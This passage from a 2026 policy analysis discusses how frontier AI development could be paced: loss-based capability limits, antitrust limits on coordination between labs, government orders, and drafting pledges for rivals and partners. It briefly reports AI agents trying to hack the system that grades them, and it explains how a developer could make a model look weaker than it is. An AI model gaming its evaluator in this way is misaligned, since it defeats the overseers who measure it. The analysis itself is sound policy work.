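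OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss on this code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, a small drop considering how much the models had changed.

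Pachocki admits that publishing these figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to computing power as a basis for pacing, because much recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently. Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on loss would cover at least the part of that progress that improves pretraining.

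Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table uses figures from Kaplan's reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and adds an invented limit of 0.89. A higher score on Anthropic's index means a more capable model.

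| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Allowed under a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. It would also have pushed companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face attack gives this worry some support because, according to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

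A company could also change its model's score without changing the model's abilities. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/16. If its developer treated the two fragments as one longer fragment, the perplexity would rise from 4 to 16 and the loss from 1.39 to 2.77, so the model would appear much weaker and further from the limit. Measuring loss per character instead of per fragment would mostly fix this. But a developer could still save most of its code data for a later stage of training, so that the model did badly on a code test after pretraining and learned to program afterwards.

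Each company also uses its own private code as the test, so a value of 0.8 at Anthropic is not equivalent to 0.8 at OpenAI. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. An outside evaluator could test every company's model on the same hidden text, but it would need access to the models from before reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give each other this access when they tested each other's released models in 2025.

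Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than loss alone, but it would give companies more to argue about. They would need to agree beforehand whether to stop a model that passed only two of the three limits.

### What each promise tells the two audiences

| Promise | What a competitor learns | What a partner learns | Could outsiders see a breach? | Risk under US competition law |
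|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | The company will give up some of its lead now | Upgrades may be late, and a less careful supplier may get ahead | Rarely, without employees or evaluators inside | Low if the company really decides alone |
| Conditional pause | The company may match its restraint | The company does not intend to stay behind for long | Hardly, if the company judges the conditions | Moderate, since a public offer may look like an invitation to collude |
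| Help for a competitor that is ahead | The company may not race it to the end | One supplier may leave the market | Open competition is visible, but the company can deny that its promise applies yet | High if the two agree to stop competing |
| Shared limit | Everyone who signs faces the same ceiling | Upgrades may stop until safeguards improve | Yes, if outsiders run the tests | High without government backing |

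### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement. If several companies agree to slow down, customers may get worse products than they would have under competition, and good intentions may not be a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because they thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify the agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous.

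Companies already face this risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Subscribers are partners in the sense used here, so the suit is a legal example of the two-audience problem. In effect, it accuses the companies of reassuring one another in a way that harmed their customers.

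A company that publicly offers to pause if its competitors do could also face antitrust trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pursued companies for inviting competitors to collude even when nobody accepted, including one that made its offer on a call with investors. Those cases concerned prices, and a regulator might be more lenient about a safety proposal, but a company's lawyers would still want it to announce commitments that don't depend on what competitors do.

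Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" because it suspects them of trying to keep newcomers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubts the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

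The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some parts of these proposals better than others. A ceiling on capability would help companies that are behind, because they could catch up while the leader waited. Expensive testing would favour the leaders, since only a few rich companies can easily pay for it. To answer the critics, a drafter could keep the ceiling and find public money for the tests.

When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. The competition lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.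 Sharing test methods and incident reports is probably lawful. The legality of a private agreement not to train any model past a certain loss is much more doubtful, but Congress could remove that doubt by imposing the limit itself, because obeying a law is not collusion.

### When the government can overrule the company

The June 2026 order showed that the US government can make a company withdraw a model, and the government may also demand that a company supply one. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in national emergencies, to make Anthropic provide its models without its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and his department designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. No court has settled whether the law could force a developer to remove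 a model's safeguards, so a competitor or foreign government that relies on a company's promise not to build weapons with its models has to allow for that possibility.

The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September does little about this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums these up as an instruction to "police yourselves". None of these commitments limits what the government may order.

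A company has the most control over models it has not yet trained. If it has a finished model that can disable a power grid, officials can demand it within days. If the company has kept a promise not to train one, officials would have to find chips, data and willing engineers, which would take months and be hard to hide from the company's staff. A pause on training is therefore easier to maintain under government pressure than a pledge to restrict a model's use, though a government could still turn to a more willing developer.

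Government orders could also undo a shared limit. If the US government told one company to exceed the limit for a military project, the others might consider themselves released as soon as they found out. Companies could agree in advance to tell one another and their customers when an order forces them to break a commitment, without revealing what the order is for. In June, Anthropic was able to explain publicly why its models had gone offline, but a secret order to supply a model might forbid any such explanation. The company's competitors and customers would then keep relying on a promise it could no longer keep.

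## Drafting one commitment for two audiences

A government will find it hard to change a promise once a rival has seen it. If it later narrows the promise to satisfy a partner, the rival will see the change as a retreat. The government therefore has to resolve most of the conflict between what the two audiences want before it offers anything.

### The order of work

Suppose a leader wants to promise not to use AI in a first strike. Its drafters could work in this order:

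1. List what each audience fears, and what would ease each fear. Beijing may fear both that American AI will disarm it and that export controls will hold it back. A pledge about weapons addresses only the fear of being disarmed.
2. Choose the smallest promise that addresses the rival's main fear. Drafters can strike out one clause at a time and ask whether the rival would still hold back. If it would, the clause can go, because it may give up something a partner relies on. A promise can also be too small, as a promise of human control would be here.
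3. Consult partners before the rival sees the text. The leader should ask what they would lose and what could replace it. If it asks whether they approve, it hands each of them a veto.
4. Add compensation that the partner values and the rival can tolerate, as Polaris submarines did for Turkey. For this pledge, it might be interceptors that cannot leave the partner's airspace, or a firm supply of models for repairing software. The partner should have them before the promise takes effect.
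5. Decide what to make public. Both audiences need to see the promise, its exceptions and the compensation. Unrepaired software flaws and methods of attack should stay secret.
6. Arrange checks, and ask how soon the rival would notice a breach. If it would notice after a year but needs to respond within six months, the check comes too late to protect it.
7. Set terms for review and exit. Models change so quickly that a review every five years would be useless. A leader that wants to leave should have to give the rival enough notice to adjust. The partner's compensation should continue if the agreement with the rival ends, since the partner will probably need it most then.

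If the compensation alarms the rival, drafters may have to reduce it or enlarge the promise, and then consult the partner again. Consultation is also risky, because a partner that dislikes the promise can leak it to block it. To limit that risk, the leader can show each partner only the clauses that affect it and keep its own fallback positions private.

The best precedent comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, in which Washington showed Moscow the same written answers it had given its allies.

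### When the audiences compare messages

CSET also considered "multivalent signaling", in which a sender gives more than one signal, and found that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. For example, matching messages from government and company leaders can make a commitment more believable. But officials may misread a signal if they don't know enough about the technology to judge it.

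A signal can also harm its sender in unintended ways. The US government has promoted "democratic AI", AI designed around human rights, civil liberties and privacy. CSET thinks this conveys American values powerfully but could cause a rift with partners that do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Washington's newer AI partners include Gulf monarchies, which could reasonably suspect that the message is aimed at them.

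Conflicting public and private messages do more harm than a badly judged public one, because each audience may act on its own version. Suppose a leader publishes a pledge with an exception for "partners", then privately tells Beijing that Taiwan doesn't count as a partner and tells Taipei that it does. Beijing postpones a military build-up and Taipei a cyber-defence programme. Once either discovers the other message, both will know that the leader was willing to deceive them and will have little reason to believe the correction. Whoever finds out first can also use the secret against the leader, as Moscow seems to have done in Turkey.

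A leader can still keep some things from one audience, such as detailed test scores, as long as that audience knows they exist.

CSET recommends tabletop exercises and dialogues with both allies and competitors to find out how others understand a signal. Before announcing a commitment, a government could ask one group of officials to read it as Beijing would and another to read it as Tokyo would. Both groups should also read everything else the government plans to say that week. CSET drew on existing research and three case studies, so its work helps explain how messages go wrong but doesn't measure how often this happens.

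### What Washington said in September and November 2026

The American government prepared its Asian partners for both meetings with Xi, mostly by repeating that it would protect them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio met the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers twice in July, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). They met again in New York on 21 September, three days before Xi came to the White House. The Korea Times' *Korea, US, Japan reaffirm N. Korea's denuclearization goal, urge dialogue* (2026) reports that the United States called its commitments to defend both countries "ironclad" and "backed by America's unmatched military strength, including its nuclear capabilities". The three ministers also opposed any unilateral attempt to change the status quo between China and Taiwan.

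Washington took further steps before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. The three ministers met in Atlanta on 30 October, and the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Two days later, Trump met the leaders of Japan, India and Australia in Manila for the first Quad summit in two years. *日米豪印首脳がマニラで会合 2027年に哨戒機で初の共同演習へ* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the four countries strongly opposed changing the status quo by force or coercion and plan their first joint exercise with patrol aircraft in 2027.

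Rubio had already tried to prepare Beijing for the Manila summit. According to The Korea Times' *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (2026), he denied that the Quad was an anti-China coalition but acknowledged that its concerns about certain behaviour repeatedly involve one country. This is a reasonable way to address two audiences because he said both things in public, so neither could later feel deceived.

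American messages about AI were less consistent. In September, the White House announced the incident channel a day after Trump publicly rejected new guardrails. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes Xi as saying the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview.

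In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reports. The two positions are compatible, since a country can race to build better AI and still want a person to approve air strikes. But a Chinese planner who had just read the new American chip restrictions might not separate the two. The planner would also remember that the two governments discussed AI guardrails in May and signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

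Outsiders know what the presidents said in private only from officials' accounts, and each side chose what to report. Bessent described a military understanding that China left out of its account. According to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), China's account included Xi's call for Washington to do the "right thing" on Taiwan but no mention of American arms sales to the island. A partner therefore could not check whether Trump had told Xi in private what Washington was saying in public.

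### How partners reacted

Taiwanese officials directed their public anger at Beijing and expressed confidence in Washington. In September, Xi told Trump he hoped the United States would oppose Taiwanese independence. AsiaOne's *Taiwan denounces Xi's comments to Trump as 'distortion of facts'* (2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry called this a "distortion of the facts". Two days later, the deputy foreign minister said American policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

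In November, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the Shenzhen talks. Hours later, China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026)). That was already Washington's position, as Jerdén and colleagues explain, and Beijing wants "does not support" changed to "opposes". Still, the timing made Taipei look badly informed. Focus Taiwan also reported that the White House's fact sheet on the September talks omitted Taiwan, so Beijing's version went largely unchallenged. A leader could avoid this with little effort by showing a partner what it had said about them, then publishing it the same day.

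Japanese and South Korean officials also sounded calm. After a dinner in Manila, a Japanese foreign ministry official told AFP that Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had "confirmed close cooperation" on the region, according to EconoTimes' *Takaichi, Trump Confirm Close Indo-Pacific Cooperation in Manila* (2026). South Korea's foreign ministry sounded slightly less positive after the New York meeting, citing growing international uncertainty as a reason for closer coordination. Such statements are weak evidence of confidence, because a government that depends on American protection has little to gain by publicly doubting it.

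Commentators described much more anxiety. Before the September summit, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US allies fret their position could be weakened in China talks* that America's Asian allies feared losing ground. Afterwards, Roy (2026) noted in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips* that Japanese and South Korean leaders approach Trump with trepidation, whereas he welcomed Xi at the airport. Roy may well be right about the mood in Tokyo and Seoul, but neither government has to act on it.

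European states had no seat in the Quad or in Rubio's talks with Japan and South Korea. Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre, concluded that Xi's warm reception in September had won him few substantive American concessions, though this is an analyst's judgement and not Sweden's official position. On AI, the European Commission's sharpest complaint of the year was about Washington cutting off access to models in June, which was unrelated to a deal with China. Three European governments still planned to join the San Francisco Declaration.

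Most of partners' anxiety over the summits concerned Taiwan, military protection or trade. The trade results were modest. The two governments extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027 and published proposals to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. On AI, Washington eased no export controls in September, and neither the incident channel nor the military understanding took anything away from partners. Their anxiety is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a serious American promise of restraint in AI.

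It does suggest that they would connect such a promise with everything else under negotiation. If Trump announced an AI pledge at the same summit as another pause in arms sales to Taiwan, Taipei would assume that he had traded one for the other, and nobody could tell whether the pledge or the pause had caused the alarm. A leader could announce the pledge on a separate occasion, or state in the text that it does not depend on arms sales. Either choice would give up the chance to trade concessions across subjects, which some negotiators would regret.

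Washington prepared much better on the alliances than on the military AI understanding. Partners are unlikely to have commented on the understanding's wording, since neither government has published any. If Trump and Xi plan to put it in writing in Miami in mid-December, American officials have a few days to show Tokyo and Seoul a draft first.

### Three packages compared

Drafters can use the thresholds worked out earlier to compare packages. As before, the rival would lose 3 from war and 20 from domination, while the partner would lose 1 by building its own programme and 20 if abandoned. The confidence levels in this table are invented.

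| Package | Rival's confidence (needs 0.85) | Partner's confidence (needs 0.95) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-strike pledge without exceptions | 0.90 | 0.85 | The partner starts its own programme |
| The same pledge with a broad exception for defending partners | 0.82 | 0.96 | The rival attacks |
| A narrower exception, with partner-hosted compute and joint testing | 0.87 | 0.96 | The rival holds back and the partner stays |

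The rival finds the unqualified pledge the most believable. Its expected loss from holding back is 0.10 × 20 = 2, less than the 3 it would lose in a war. But the partner worries that the leader has given up weapons it might need on the partner's behalf. The partner's expected loss from relying on the leader is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so it would rather have its own programme, at a loss of 1.

With the broad exception, the partner's expected loss falls to 0.8, so it stays. But the rival sees the exception as an excuse that the leader could use at any time. The rival's expected loss from holding back rises to 0.18 × 20 = 3.6, so it prefers war.

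The narrower exception covers only attacks on a partner that did not start the fighting. On its own, it would leave the partner less confident than the broad version does, but data centres on the partner's territory make up the difference by giving the partner some control over its supply. The rival still dislikes the exception, and may dislike the data centres too, but joint tests give it some evidence about the leader's known models. The rival's expected loss is 2.6, so it holds back.

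Now suppose the rival decides that its loss from domination would be 40 instead of 20, perhaps because it has learned from a new model what an attack could do. Its threshold rises to 1 − 3/40, or 0.925. Although the leader has kept its word and left the text unchanged, the third package no longer works, because the rival's expected loss is now 0.13 × 40 = 5.2. The unqualified pledge would not work either.

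The third package was fragile even before the loss doubled. At a confidence of 0.87, the rival stops holding back once its possible loss exceeds 3/0.13, or about 23, which is an increase of just over 15 per cent.

As in the earlier model, a rival that doubts the leader will gain a decisive advantage needs less confidence. If it puts the chance of that advantage below about 58 per cent, its expected loss stays below 3 and it would still accept the third package, even with 40 at stake. So the leader could also try to lower the rival's estimate of how far ahead the leader will get, for instance by agreeing to limit its lead. That might worry partners who rely on the lead for protection.

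The example shows that drafters can't add the two audiences' confidence together. Making a partner surer than it needs to be does nothing to reassure a rival that is not sure enough. The example also shows that a package can stop working when only the stakes change, which is why review terms matter.

The example cannot show that partner-hosted compute and joint testing would produce confidence levels of 0.87 and 0.96. The third package passes by only 0.02 with the rival and 0.01 with the partner, and no intelligence service can measure another government's beliefs that finely. The example also assumes that each audience is a single actor, uninfluenced by the other. A rival that saw the partner start its own AI programme might become less confident too, so the unqualified pledge could satisfy neither.

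Drafters can still use the method if they ask for rankings instead of numbers. Officials who know Beijing well can probably say which of two texts it would trust more, and which clause makes the difference, even if they cannot say whether its confidence would be 0.82 or 0.87.

### Signs that a commitment is failing

**A partner starts an independent programme.** Many countries support their own AI industries for ordinary economic reasons, so a new national laboratory proves little. It is more worrying if a partner pays extra to duplicate something the leader already supplies, especially for cyber-defence or the power grid, or if several partners pool their chips without inviting the leader.

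A partner might make such a decision because it has lost confidence or because its own programme has become cheaper, and the leader should find out which. A stronger promise is more likely to help if the partner has lost confidence.

A rival government that disperses or hides its chips in many small sites, underground halls or military bases may expect an attack or be preparing to break an agreement. Hiding chips also weakens any checks the two sides have agreed on.

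But Chinese developers have other reasons to move their computing. The new American limits on renting chips abroad may lead them to build more at home even if nobody in Beijing fears an attack, and electricity supply also affects where companies build. A better sign of fear is a site far from cheap power and good network connections, with more protection than a business would pay for. Before drawing conclusions, the leader could raise such a site in the AI dialogue and offer to exchange lists of large sites.

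**Both rivals and partners may ask for written terms.** Khrushchev wanted the promise about the Jupiter missiles in writing, and Taiwan asked to publish the Six Assurances. Such a request can mean that the audience no longer trusts the leader's word, or that it trusts the present government but not the next one.

This is the most useful of the three signs because the audience says what it fears while the leader can still address it. Refusing the request would tend to confirm the doubt. Before answering, the leader should compare the request with what the other audience has asked for. If Tokyo wants a written right to American help before an attack begins, and Beijing wants a written ban on acting before an attack begins, no wording can satisfy both, and the leader needs to know that before a crisis.
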